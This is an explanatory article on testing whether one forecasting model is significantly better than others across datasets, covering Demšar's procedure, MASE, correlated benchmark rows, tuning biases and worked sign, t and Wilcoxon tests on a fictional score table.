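# Testing whether one forecasting model is significantly better than others across datasets

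## What it means to call a forecasting model significantly better

Time series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity, such as hourly electricity demand or a shop's daily sales, from its past values. Researchers compare forecasting models by running them on the same datasets and measuring their errors. A dataset is a collection of one or more time series from one origin. One common error measure, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides a model's absolute error by that of a naive forecast on past data, and lower values are better. The results form a table with N datasets in rows and k models in columns. Researchers usually print the best value in each row in bold, average each column, and conclude that one model is better than the others, often "significantly better".

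In statistics, a difference is significant when chance alone would rarely produce one like it, whereas in everyday English a significant difference is a big one. A very small advantage can therefore be significant if it recurs across many datasets, while a large average advantage that comes from a single dataset may not be. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, point out that most forecasting studies report a single summary number per model, which could reflect a real advance or random variation.

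The usual procedure for telling the two apart comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Demšar (2006) described it in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, and forecasters adopted it with few changes.

### Chance, errors and power

A significance test of two forecasting models, A and B, starts from the assumption that neither has an advantage. Under this assumption, called the null hypothesis, any gap between them in the table comes from which datasets happened to be included.

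Suppose model A has the lower error on nine of ten datasets. Under the null hypothesis, each dataset is a fair coin toss between the two models, so the probability that one of them wins at least nine is 22 in 1,024, or 2.1%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the models were equal. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, so nine wins out of ten count as significant, but eight, with a p-value of 10.9%, do not.

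A p-value of 2.1% does not mean there is a 2.1% chance that the models are equal, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that they are.

One way the test can go wrong is a false positive, where it declares a difference between models that are equal. The 5% threshold is meant to cap how often this happens, but the actual rate may differ. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) checked this on GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard that ranks forecasting models on 28 datasets, by resampling the datasets so that no true difference remained between entries. The paper's main test still declared a difference 5.2% of the time, close to the 5% target. A common alternative based on resampling did so 6.1% of the time, and up to 9.5% in simulations where scores from the same dataset were correlated.

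A false negative is a real difference that the test misses. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists, and it is often low in forecasting comparisons. Suppose A truly beats B on 70% of all datasets of the relevant kind, which most practitioners would consider a solid advantage. With ten datasets, A reaches the required nine wins only about 15% of the time. With thirty datasets, the threshold is 21 wins, and A reaches it about 59% of the time. Counting wins is one of the weaker tests, but even the stronger ones have little power with ten datasets when the advantage is modest.

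A non-significant difference between two models does not show that they perform equally well. *RAID* (2026), a study of forecasting for items with little or no history, compares eleven methods on nine datasets. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had the best mean rank at 2.1, against 3.8 for the next two models, but its lead was significant only over the three weakest methods. The study treats the leading models as statistically tied and notes that telling them apart would take more datasets or a finer analysis of the individual scores.

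The discussion so far assumed two models chosen in advance. Someone reading a results table may instead pick the model with the lowest average error and then ask whether it is better than the rest. This favours lucky models. Suppose ten models are equally good, each with a true average MASE of 0.80, and the choice of datasets shifts each measured average independently, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the ten averages will typically be about 0.77. With a hundred such models, it will be about 0.75. The best score improves as more models are added, even though no model is better than any other. A two-model test between the winner and a baseline therefore overstates the evidence, because it reuses the scores by which the winner was chosen.

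Selection also happens before the table exists, when researchers try several settings of their own model and keep the best. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on a method for rebalancing classification data, notes that a significant test result does not remove the resulting bias if researchers chose the settings on the same portions of data they use for the test. Statistical corrections can account for the comparisons in the table, but not for variants that researchers tried and left out.

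### One dataset, these datasets, or datasets like these

The claim that model A is significantly better than model B can answer three different questions, and papers do not always specify which one.

One is whether A is better than B on a single series or dataset. Here chance enters through the random seed used in training or through the period that happened to serve as the test set. *FreqLens* (2026) gives a typical example. It compares its model with two competitors using t-tests over five training seeds, separately on a weather dataset and a traffic dataset, and reports p-values below 0.001 for squared error on both. The gaps were between 70 and 250 times the variation across seeds, so retraining the models would almost certainly reproduce the result on those two datasets. Whether the model would win on a third dataset is something that no number of extra seeds could settle. (Even on the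 weather data, the advantage over one competitor disappeared when the measure was absolute error, with a p-value of 0.621.)

Another question is whether A is better than B on these N datasets taken together. Comparing the published means is enough to answer it because, as Sikder and Pillutla point out, they are exact on the fixed evaluation set. A company that will only ever forecast the series in the table can pick the model with the lowest average error. The only test it needs is a check that training noise does not change the ranking.

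The remaining question is whether A would also be better on other datasets like these. Most readers of a forecasting paper want to know this because they have their own data and hope the ranking carries over. Demšar's tests address this question, which Shchur and colleagues phrase as "Does model j consistently outperform model k under different benchmark compositions?" The datasets are a sample, like the patients in a medical trial, and the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the population.

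The sample size is therefore the number of datasets. Demšar stresses that it is not the number of examples in each dataset or the number of training and testing rounds. He says it can be as small as five and is usually well below 30. A benchmark with 20 datasets and 100,000 forecasts on each has a sample size of 20. The many forecasts per dataset make each score more reliable, which Demšar requires, but they add no evidence about how the models would compare on another dataset.

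Comparing models across datasets avoids a problem with testing them on a single dataset, where overlapping training samples make results look more stable than they are and produce too many false positives. In such a comparison, the relevant variation is between datasets, so overlap within each one doesn't cause this problem if the datasets are independent of each other.

One algorithm can be significantly better than another across datasets without being significantly better on any one of them. In a thought experiment of Demšar's, algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of a thousand datasets, but the difference is never significant on any single dataset. Someone who counts only significant wins would report a zero-zero draw, yet it is hard to believe that A won all thousand times by luck.

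The tests do not define "datasets like these", so the scope of a significant result depends on what each row of the results table represents. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) compares 24 model configurations using Demšar's procedure, but each row is a house in one city. Its result can extend to similar houses there, which suits the purpose of the study, but it provides little evidence about retail sales. *SETAR-Tree* (2022), which proposes a tree-based forecasting model, ranks the models on every individual series of eight datasets and obtains a p-value below 10<sup>-30</sup>. That is very strong evidence about further series from the same eight datasets, but much weaker evidence about a ninth dataset, because only eight datasets were observed.

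The meaning of a significant result also depends on how the datasets were chosen. Researchers use public datasets, and sometimes ones that suit them, rather than a random sample of all forecasting problems. Demšar simulated a researcher who wants to show the advantages of a particular algorithm by repeatedly drawing ten datasets out of forty, favouring those on which the algorithm did well. He did this to create differences of a chosen size for the tests to detect, and remarked that doing the same in a real evaluation would be cheating. The tests can't reveal such bias because they take the sample as given, so a biased choice of datasets can produce a valid p-value for a population that is of no interest.

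### What Demšar found and what he recommended

Demšar reviewed the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from 1999 to 2003 to see how researchers handled such comparisons. Of 491 papers, 174 compared at least two algorithms by some performance score. Depending on the year, between a quarter and a half of these used some procedure to compare the algorithms overall.

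| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers comparing at least two algorithms | 19 | 45 | 25 | 31 | 54 |
| Any overall comparison | 53% | 44% | 44% | 26% | 45% |
| t-test between two algorithms | 16% | 11% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| t-tests, one algorithm against the others | 5% | 11% | 16% | 3% | 7% |
| t-tests, each against each | 16% | 13% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Counts of wins, ties and losses | 5% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
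| Counts of significant wins, ties and losses | 16% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 6% |

These papers assessed significance almost entirely with pairwise t-tests. Many others just counted wins, and some counted only the significant wins, the practice criticized in the thousand-dataset example. Only a few papers a year corrected for the number of tests. To illustrate the problem, Demšar describes a study that compares seven algorithms with all 21 possible t-tests and then lists the significant pairs. If all seven were equally good, a 5% threshold would still yield about one "significant" pair on average. He advises some caution about the percentages because not all papers described their methods clearly.

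Demšar's objection to the t-test goes beyond the missing corrections. The test uses the average difference between two models over the datasets, which is meaningful only if the differences are commensurable, so that a gap of a given size means the same thing on every dataset. Raw forecasting errors fail this condition when the datasets use different units, such as megawatts and units of shampoo sold. Scaled errors such as MASE remove the units, but a drop of 0.05 may still be trivial on one dataset and hard to achieve on another where all the good models perform similarly. Averages are also sensitive to outliers, so one very large improvement can hide mediocre performance on the other datasets. Demšar allows an exception for closely related problems, such as databases on the same disease from different hospitals.

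Ranks avoid most of these problems because they only require that the models can be put in order on each dataset. However, they ignore how much better or worse one model is than another. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes a method that is marginally better than its rivals on every series except one, where it is drastically worse. This method would rank best, though many users would not choose it.

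For comparing two models, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size but ignores their exact magnitude. For more than two, he recommends the Friedman test, which checks whether the models' mean ranks differ at all, followed by a post-hoc test to find which models differ and a diagram to display the result. He advises using as many suitable datasets as possible and not making the test's outcome the deciding factor for publication.

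### How the method reached forecasting

Forecasting had begun to move in the same direction slightly earlier. The M3 competition, a large contest between methods, had based its main conclusions on descriptive statistics, and a commentator complained that nobody had tested them. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) tested them in *The M3 Competition* by comparing each method with the best one and with the average one, a technique they say was new to the evaluation of economic forecasts. Some methods were significantly better than others, and more complex methods were no more accurate than simple ones, as the organisers had said. But they called the claim that a combination of methods beats the methods it combines "not proven". This does not refute the claim, because a test can fail to detect a real difference.

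Demšar's paper came out a few months later, and forecasters eventually cited it directly. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, used his two-stage procedure to compare eight ways of predicting several steps ahead. They tested these on the 111 series of daily UK cash machine withdrawals from the NN5 competition, treating each series as Demšar treats a dataset. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) stayed closer to Demšar's design by comparing 47 models across seven datasets. By 2022, Hewamalage and colleagues were repeating Demšar's advice in a general guide for data scientists. They also noted that comparison with the best, in the form now common in forecasting, is practically equivalent to the post-hoc test Demšar recommends for comparing all models with each other.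 The two traditions had largely merged, though the older name is still used. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting epidemics, uses the Friedman test followed by "multiple comparisons with the best" and finds no significant differences among the large pretrained models at the top.

The use of significance tests varies across machine learning. In the studies covered by *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, the share without any significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. Even so, 19 of the 71 studies relied on uncorrected pairwise tests, although they compared their proposal with a median of six competitors. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found significance tests in 46 of 101 studies, and 28 of those 46 corrected for multiple testing. The median number of tests was 24 and the maximum was 704. Medical imaging papers use tests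 less often. According to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), more than 80% of papers claim to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of those on classification and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining structures in an image) support the claim with a test.

Sikder and Pillutla found two forecasting leaderboards that attach some measure of uncertainty to their entries, one of them fev-bench. They also tested the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten of GIFT-Eval, which displays 128 entries in a strict order. One pair differed significantly before they corrected for the number of tests, and none did afterwards.

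## Building the table of scores: which datasets, which metric, what counts as one observation

The tests that Demšar recommends start from a finished table of scores, so they can't detect a poorly chosen error measure, two rows that describe the same data, or a model run with the wrong settings. Researchers make these choices before testing, and such choices can affect the result more than the choice of test does.

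The example from here on is a small table of MASE scores for four forecasting models on ten datasets. The models, datasets and scores are all fictional.

| Dataset | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
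| 7 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Average | 0.807 | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.987 |

Model A has the lowest average error and the lowest error on seven of the ten datasets. Model B has the lowest error on datasets 3 and 5, and model C on dataset 2. Model D's scores stay near 1, so its errors are about as large as those of a naive forecast on past data. For now, suppose that the ten datasets are unrelated and that all four models were tuned and run with equal care. Either assumption may fail in published tables.

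### Which datasets

Benchmarks differ a lot in which domains their datasets come from. Of the 96 datasets in fev-bench, 26 concern energy, 20 cloud computing, 20 retail and only five nature. TIME, another general benchmark, has 50 datasets, of which 16 concern nature and four energy. A model that is unusually good at forecasting electricity demand therefore has more to gain from fev-bench than from TIME. But when Shchur and colleagues recalculated the fev-bench ranking with the same total weight for every domain, it stayed nearly identical.

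Research on long-horizon forecasting, which predicts up to several hundred steps ahead, relies on a much narrower selection of datasets. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) criticizes the field for declaring winners based on marginal error reductions over a few standard datasets and fixed horizons. *RI-Loss* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a new training objective, uses a typical set of eight datasets. Four are subsets of ETT, a set of readings from electricity transformers, and the others cover exchange rates, influenza-like illness, weather and electricity consumption. A win on these datasets is much stronger evidence that a model forecasts transformer readings well than that it forecasts retail sales well.

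### A score without units

Many forecasting papers report the mean squared error (MSE), which depends on the unit of measurement. Converting an electricity series from megawatts to kilowatts multiplies its MSE by a million. An average of raw MSEs across datasets therefore mostly reflects whichever dataset has the largest MSE.

Researchers in long-horizon forecasting usually standardise each variable first, which removes the units but not the differences in difficulty between datasets. In the results of Wang and colleagues, the simple linear model DLinear has an MSE of 2.205 on the illness data at the shortest horizon and 0.140 on the electricity data. A 5% improvement on the illness data would lower the MSE by 0.11, about four fifths of DLinear's error on the electricity data.

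One dataset can then decide the ranking. In *Position*, the first version of a study that a journal published a year later, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) trained five well-known models on 14 datasets. iTransformer seemed clearly the best, with an average MSE of 0.57 against 0.71 to 0.80 for three of the others. Most of its lead came from the MotorImagery dataset, where its MSE was 1.69 and theirs ranged from 3.65 to 4.59. Without that dataset, the four models' averages lay between 0.48 and 0.51.

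MASE avoids most of this. For a single series, it is

MASE = (average of |y<sub>t</sub> − ŷ<sub>t</sub>| over the forecast period) ÷ (average of |y<sub>t</sub> − y<sub>t−m</sub>| over the past data)

where y<sub>t</sub> is the actual value at time t, ŷ<sub>t</sub> is the forecast and m is the length of the season, for example 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern. The denominator is the average error of a forecast that simply repeats the value from one season earlier. Suppose this naive forecast has missed a shop's daily shampoo sales by 20 bottles on average, and a model misses them by 15. Its MASE is 0.75. A model that misses electricity demand by 300 megawatts, where the naive forecast missed by 400, also scores 0.75. For a dataset with many series, the score is the average over the series, so a small shop counts as much as a large one.

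A model can have a MASE above 1 and still be more accurate than the naive forecast, because the denominator comes from past data and the forecast period may be harder. The model may also have to predict hundreds of steps ahead, while the naive forecast in the denominator looks back only one season. MASE is unreliable on series that consist mostly of zeros, such as sales of a rarely bought spare part, because the denominator approaches zero. Shchur and colleagues checked that this does not happen in fev-bench. They also warn that an update to a common data-handling library can change the season length that software infers, which changes the MASE. Scores copied from two different papers may therefore have different denominators.

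Scaling divides every model's error on a series by the same number, so it doesn't change how the models rank on that series. A test that uses only those ranks gives the same result with or without it. Scaling matters when we average errors over the series in a dataset, and when we compare the size of the gap between models on one dataset with the gap on another, as both the average across datasets and the Wilcoxon test do.

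The metric should also match the kind of forecast the models are meant to produce. The best forecast under absolute error is the median of the possible outcomes, and under squared error it is the mean, so a model trained for one is at a disadvantage under the other. *fev-bench* scores each model's single-value forecasts with MASE and its forecasts of a range of outcomes with a quantile loss. Under the quantile loss, the neural network TFT won 51.4% of its comparisons with other models and CatBoost, which uses decision trees, won 34.4%. Under MASE, TFT won 45.7% and CatBoost 52.4%. Both results are valid, so someone who picks the metric after seeing them can choose which of the two models ranks higher.

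Published win rates show similar gaps between MSE and mean absolute error. According to Brigato and colleagues, the paper that introduced DLinear reported wins in 50% of its comparisons by MSE but 16.7% by mean absolute error. For TimeXer, a later model, the figures were 85.7% and 60.7%.

### One number per model and dataset

Each cell of the table is a model's average score over many forecasts. In fev-bench, a model forecasts from up to 20 cut-off dates on datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 dates on those with 10 to 2,000, and one date on larger datasets. Averaging makes the score steadier, especially for datasets with only a few series.

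Models whose training involves randomness also need several training runs, and researchers must decide whether to report the average of the runs or the best one. This choice can change how the models rank. On a dataset of Beijing air quality, Brigato and colleagues trained each of five models with three random seeds. PatchTST had the worst average MSE, 0.864, but its best run had an MSE of 0.576, the second best of the five. DLinear, which hardly varies between runs, scored 0.583 on average and 0.582 in its best run. Reporting the best run favours unstable models, but someone who uses the model in practice gets one run and cannot know in advance whether it will be a good one.

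### Ties, failed runs and test data seen in training

When two models have the same score on a dataset, each usually gets the average of the ranks they occupy, so two models tied for second place both receive 2.5. The equivalent rule in fev-bench counts a tie as half a win for each model. Ties are rare among unrounded scores, but papers often print only three decimals, and ranks recalculated from those will include ties that the original scores did not have.

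Failed runs are harder to handle, because a model with no score on a dataset can't be ranked there. Omitting the dataset for that model alone would reward it for failing on a hard problem. *fev-bench* gives a model that crashes or runs out of time the score of the seasonal naive forecast. In its published results, this affected one task for TabPFN-TS and four for an ensemble of statistical methods.

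Some runs finish but produce unusable scores. In the experiments of Brigato and colleagues, the model TimeMixer failed to converge in some runs on the exchange-rate data, where its average MSE was 33,705. This raised its average over all 14 datasets to 2,408, while every other model's average was below 1. Its mean rank, the average of its positions on the individual datasets, was 3.00, the midpoint for five models. Ranks limit the effect of such a failure because no model can do worse than last on any one dataset, but they also hide how large the failure was, which is the drawback noted earlier.

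The last kind of problematic cell comes from pretrained models, which are trained on large collections of public data. If the test dataset was in that collection, the score doesn't show how the model performs on unfamiliar data. *fev-bench* requires contributors to report, for each task, whether any part of the dataset was in the training data. It replaces the affected scores with those of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest model at the time of release that had seen none of the data and used only each series' own past values.

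Shchur and colleagues considered leaving out the affected tasks instead. Leaving them out only for the model in question would mean that models no longer had scores on the same set of tasks, and leaving them out for every model would permanently shrink the benchmark with each contaminated submission. In their own results, dropping the ten tasks that at least one model had seen left the ranking unchanged, but they had to omit Moirai-2.0 from this check because it had seen 28% of the tasks.

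Inserted scores do affect comparisons between particular models, however. A model trained on the test datasets of 28 tasks ties with Chronos-Bolt on all 28, which narrows the measured gap between them. A model weaker than Chronos-Bolt gains from the replacement. On Chronos Benchmark II, an older collection of 27 tasks, 74 results are flagged for training on the test dataset. When Sikder and Pillutla replaced them with Chronos-Bolt's scores, their test could distinguish one pair of neighbouring models in the top ten, up from none.

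The whole arrangement depends on honest reporting, since no reliable method exists for detecting whether a model has seen a given series.

### Rows that repeat each other

The tests assume that the rows are independent, meaning that knowing which model won on one row doesn't help you predict which won on another, beyond what the models' general quality would suggest. Forecasting tables often violate this assumption because one dataset can appear in several rows as separate tasks, where a task is one dataset at one sampling frequency and one forecast horizon. Several datasets may also come from the same source, such as one company or one measuring station.

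ETT is the best-known case. Its four subsets contain the same seven variables, recorded between July 2016 and July 2018. Two subsets have hourly readings, with 17,420 time points each, and the other two have the same measurements every 15 minutes, with 69,680 each. Long-horizon papers test each subset at four horizons, usually 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, so one source produces 16 rows.

In the example table, model A beats model B on eight of the ten datasets. Counting wins, as in the earlier coin-toss calculation, gives a p-value of 10.9%, which is not significant. If the researcher reports every dataset at four horizons, and the winner on each dataset is the same at all four, A wins 32 rows out of 40. The p-value falls to 0.02%, even though no datasets have been added.

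In practice, the rows from one source agree only partly. What matters is the correlation c between the differences in score of the two models on rows from the same source. If a source contributes r rows, they carry about as much evidence as

r ÷ (1 + (r − 1) × c)

independent rows. Sikder and Pillutla estimated c for pairs of leading models on GIFT-Eval and found values from 0 to 0.51, with a median of 0.14. Four datasets on that leaderboard contribute eight tasks each. At the median correlation, eight such tasks carry as much evidence as about four independent ones, and at the highest correlation, fewer than two. Adding more tasks from the same dataset helps less and less: at a correlation of 0.14, no number of them can match more than about seven independent rows.

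Ignoring the correlation between tasks produces too many false positives. In simulations with the layout of GIFT-Eval, a resampling procedure that treated every task as independent found a significant difference between equally good models in 10% to 35% of cases, instead of the intended 5%.

The number of rows in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the amount of evidence in it. Sikder and Pillutla counted the independent sources in several benchmarks:

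| Benchmark | Rows with scores | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 97 | 28 |
| fev-bench | 100 | 39 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 27 | 19 |
| TIME | 98 | 39 |
| BOOM | 6,750 | 2,554 series, or 23 domains |

Counting datasets involves judgement. Shchur and colleagues count 55 datasets in GIFT-Eval, apparently because they treat versions of the same data at different frequencies as separate datasets. They designed their own benchmark to avoid repeating a dataset at several horizons, but its 100 tasks still come from only 39 families of related data. They compute confidence intervals by resampling the 100 tasks as though all were independent, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

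Benchmarks also share data sources. At least nine of the 39 families in fev-bench, and seven of the 27 tasks in Chronos Benchmark II, share a source with GIFT-Eval. Wins on two of these leaderboards are therefore not independent evidence that a model is better.

### Series or datasets as rows

When a dataset contains many series, researchers can give each series its own row or average the series' scores into one row for the dataset. *SETAR-Tree* ranked its models on every series of eight datasets, while *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* used one row for each of its seven datasets.

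Using series as rows produces a very large sample, but the series in one dataset are rarely independent. A public holiday or a heatwave affects most shops or most households at once. SETAR-Tree also trains one model on all the series in a dataset, so a poor model makes the forecasts worse for every series. Datasets with many series also count for more, so the result may depend mainly on the one or two largest. Using datasets as rows avoids these problems but leaves few observations, and seven rows are very few for comparing 47 models.

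What should count as one observation depends on where the user wants to apply the result. BOOM contains monitoring data from computer systems. When Sikder and Pillutla treated each of its 2,554 series as an independent source, their test separated all nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models. When they grouped the series into 23 domains, one of which holds 44% of the rows, it separated five. The first analysis suits someone who will forecast more series from the same systems, provided the series are independent, while the second comes closer to testing whether the ranking would hold for a new kind of system.

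A simple compromise is to average the differences between two models within each source and run the test on the averages. This uses all the data but counts each source as one observation. In the simulations mentioned above, a t-test on such averages had a false-positive rate between 4.7% and 5.5%, about as good as more elaborate corrections. Doubtful cases about which datasets share a source may matter less than one would expect. Merging related datasets in GIFT-Eval reduced the 28 sources to 19, but the smallest difference the leaderboard could detect barely changed, from 6.80 to 6.75 places in mean rank.

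Researchers should decide how to group datasets before they see the scores, because even a sound grouping can bias the result if they choose it based on which model wins. The paper that introduced iTransformer averaged the four ETT subsets into one row because they are so similar, which is statistically sound. But Brigato and colleagues point out that iTransformer was not the best model on those subsets. It won 33.3% of the comparisons by MSE when every subset and horizon was counted separately, and 71.4% after averaging over both.

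### How RI-Loss counted its datasets

Wang and colleagues followed Demšar's procedure, in which the test statistic depends on the number of rows in the table. They trained five forecasting models with the usual loss function and again with their own, which made ten models to compare. Their Friedman test on the models' mean ranks gave a statistic of 235.6 for MSE, against a threshold of 1.9135.

The paper defines N as the number of datasets, which is eight. With ten models, that would give a 5% threshold of about 2.03, but the printed value is 1.9135, the threshold for 32 rows. The authors evidently counted each dataset once at each of its four horizons. Sixteen of those rows come from ETT, and if ETT counts as one source, the table contains five independent sources.

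The published statistic is hard to reproduce. Ranking the MSEs printed in the paper gives about 156 with 32 rows. Averaging over the horizons first gives about 28 with eight rows, and merging the ETT subsets as well gives about 19 with five. The published figure may have been computed from scores other than the printed ones, or it may be an error.

All of these values are far above their thresholds, so we can still conclude that the ten models are not all equal. This is not surprising, because the table includes Informer, a 2021 model whose error on one of the ETT subsets is about ten times that of its competitors. The comparisons between individual models are less reliable, because counting each dataset four times halves the critical difference, the gap in mean rank required for significance. The paper also reports that the new loss function did better in 133 of 160 cases, but those cases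 are five models on the same 32 rows, so they too come from five sources.

### Questions about events

The same issue arises in benchmarks that ask for the probability of an event instead of the next values of a series. ForecastBench tests language models and people on questions drawn from prediction markets and from regularly updated data. The usual score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. It has no units and needs no scaling, but the questions are often related. "Will the central bank cut rates in March?", "Will mortgage rates fall below 6% by June?" and "Will the stock index end the quarter higher?" may all depend on one decision, so a model could get all three right through a single lucky guess. If a benchmark has ten questions on each of 20 events, and the correlation between questions about the same event is 0.5, the formula above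 shows that the 200 questions provide about as much evidence as 36 independent ones. An analyst can group the questions by event and treat each group as one source, although deciding which questions share an event is harder than recognising that two datasets come from the same transformer.

### Errors that affect every row

Some faults in a table affect one model in the same way on every dataset. Significance tests cannot detect these faults because the tests measure how much the comparison varies from row to row, and adding datasets makes the wrong result look more certain.

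Unequal tuning is a common example. Brigato and colleagues traced the published scores of DLinear on the weather data at a horizon of 96 steps. The original paper reported an MSE of 0.176, but several later papers that used DLinear as a baseline reported 0.195 or 0.196. One reason is that researchers had begun to give every model the same 96 steps of history to be fair, although DLinear's developers had warned that it underfits with fewer than 336. When Brigato and colleagues tuned the model themselves, including the history length, its MSE fell 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) notes that most comparisons still use 96 steps and lists the neglect of this setting among the shortcomings that prevent fair comparison.

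With equal tuning, the differences between recent models largely disappear. Brigato and colleagues compared five models with a sixth, iPatch, which they built for the purpose. iPatch had the best mean rank, but the Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.95, so the ranks differed no more than one would expect from equally good models. They found a significant difference in only one of the 15 pairs, where iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets. Even that difference is doubtful, because the exact two-sided p-value for 11 wins out of 14 is 5.7%, and four of the 14 datasets are subsets of ETT and so are not independent.

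The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), extended the comparison to eight models on the 14 datasets, with about 5,000 trained networks. It again concluded that slight changes to the experimental set-up or the metric are enough to overturn the belief that each new model improves on the last.

Pretrained models need no tuning for each dataset, but their results still depend on how they are run. Sikder and Pillutla ran four openly available models on 70 GIFT-Eval tasks from 14 sources, once with the history length in the leaderboard's reference code and once with only the last 512 steps. Using only 512 steps increased errors by 15.3% for both TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, and by 6.2% for Moirai-2.0. The 2.7% increase for Chronos-Bolt was too small to distinguish from chance. For TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, the error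 rose on 64 of the 70 tasks and in 13 of the 14 sources.

For comparison, the gap between the best and worst of the ten leading entries on the same tasks was 11.8%. The estimated effects for the two most affected models are larger, but their 95% intervals start at about 4%, so the true effects could be smaller than the gap. The experiment still shows that a setting leaderboards do not record can matter about as much as the choice among the top ten models.

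An effect of this size would reverse the result in the example table. Suppose that whoever built the table gave model B only 512 steps of history, and that this raised its error by 15.3% on every dataset. With its full history, B would have had an average MASE of 0.736 instead of 0.849, ahead of A's 0.807. It would have beaten A on nine of the ten datasets instead of two, and counting wins would have given a p-value of 2.1% in B's favour. A reader could not tell from the original table that B's history had been shortened.

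The only protection is to know how each model was run. Sikder and Pillutla propose that leaderboards record five things for every entry: the history the model actually received, the rule for combining scores, the number and spacing of the forecast windows, any scaling of the input, and the number of random samples behind each forecast. When they had Toto return a single forecast per series instead of the median of 256 samples, its error differed from the leaderboard's published figures by 5.5%, which they attribute mainly to the number of samples. The score files that leaderboards currently publish include none of this information.

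## Testing one model against one other

Suppose a researcher planned from the start to compare only models A and B from the example table. A single planned comparison needs no correction for the number of tests. Researchers mostly use the paired t-test, the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for this. All three begin by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each dataset. In the table below, the difference is B's MASE minus A's, so a positive number means A was more accurate.

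| Dataset | A | B | Difference | Rank of its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | +0.03 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | +0.12 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 7 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.79 | +0.02 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.74 | +0.08 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.92 | +0.04 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.10 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.01 | +0.06 | 6 |

### The paired t-test

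The paired t-test measures the average gap and compares it with how much the gap varies between datasets:

t = d̄ ÷ (s ÷ √N)

Here d̄ is the average of the differences, s is their standard deviation and N is the number of datasets. The denominator, called the standard error, estimates how much d̄ would typically vary from one sample of N datasets to another. In the example, d̄ is 0.042 and s is 0.055, so the standard error is 0.017 and t is 2.42.

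If the models were equally good on average and the differences were normally distributed, t would follow Student's t distribution with N − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom and would fall beyond ±2.26 in 5% of cases. The observed t of 2.42 has a p-value of 0.039, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Subtracting the scores first matters because it removes the variation between easy and hard datasets, which affects both models alike. A t-test that treats A's ten scores and B's ten scores as two separate groups keeps that variation, which hides the gap between the models and gives t = 0.76 and a p-value of about 0.45.

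### The sign test

The sign test is the coin-toss calculation from earlier, which counts wins regardless of their size. A's eight wins out of ten give a p-value of 0.109, so A is one win short of significance.

As Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) point out in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, the sign test assumes only that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. A gap of 0.05 need not mean the same thing on two datasets, and the distribution of the differences can have any shape, but the test has low power.

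Demšar recommends splitting ties evenly between the two models and dropping one if their number is odd. But his table of critical values is too lenient for some sample sizes. According to the table, ten wins out of 13 are significant at the 5% level, but the exact p-value is 9.2%. iPatch's 11 wins out of 14 against iTransformer are also significant according to the table but not according to the exact p-value. Calculating the p-value directly from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, is safer.

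### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test also counts wins, but gives more weight to the larger ones. It has four steps:

1. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest.
2. Add up the ranks of the datasets on which A was better, and separately those on which B was better.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums, T.
4. Compare T with the values it would take if each difference were equally likely to favour either model.

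In the example, B's two wins have ranks 1 and 7, so its rank sum is 8. A's rank sum is 47. The two sums add up to 55, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10.

If the signs were random, each of the ten ranks could go to either model, which gives 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. B's sum is 8 or less in 25 of them, and A's sum is 8 or less in another 25. The two-sided p-value is therefore 50/1,024 = 0.049, just below the threshold.

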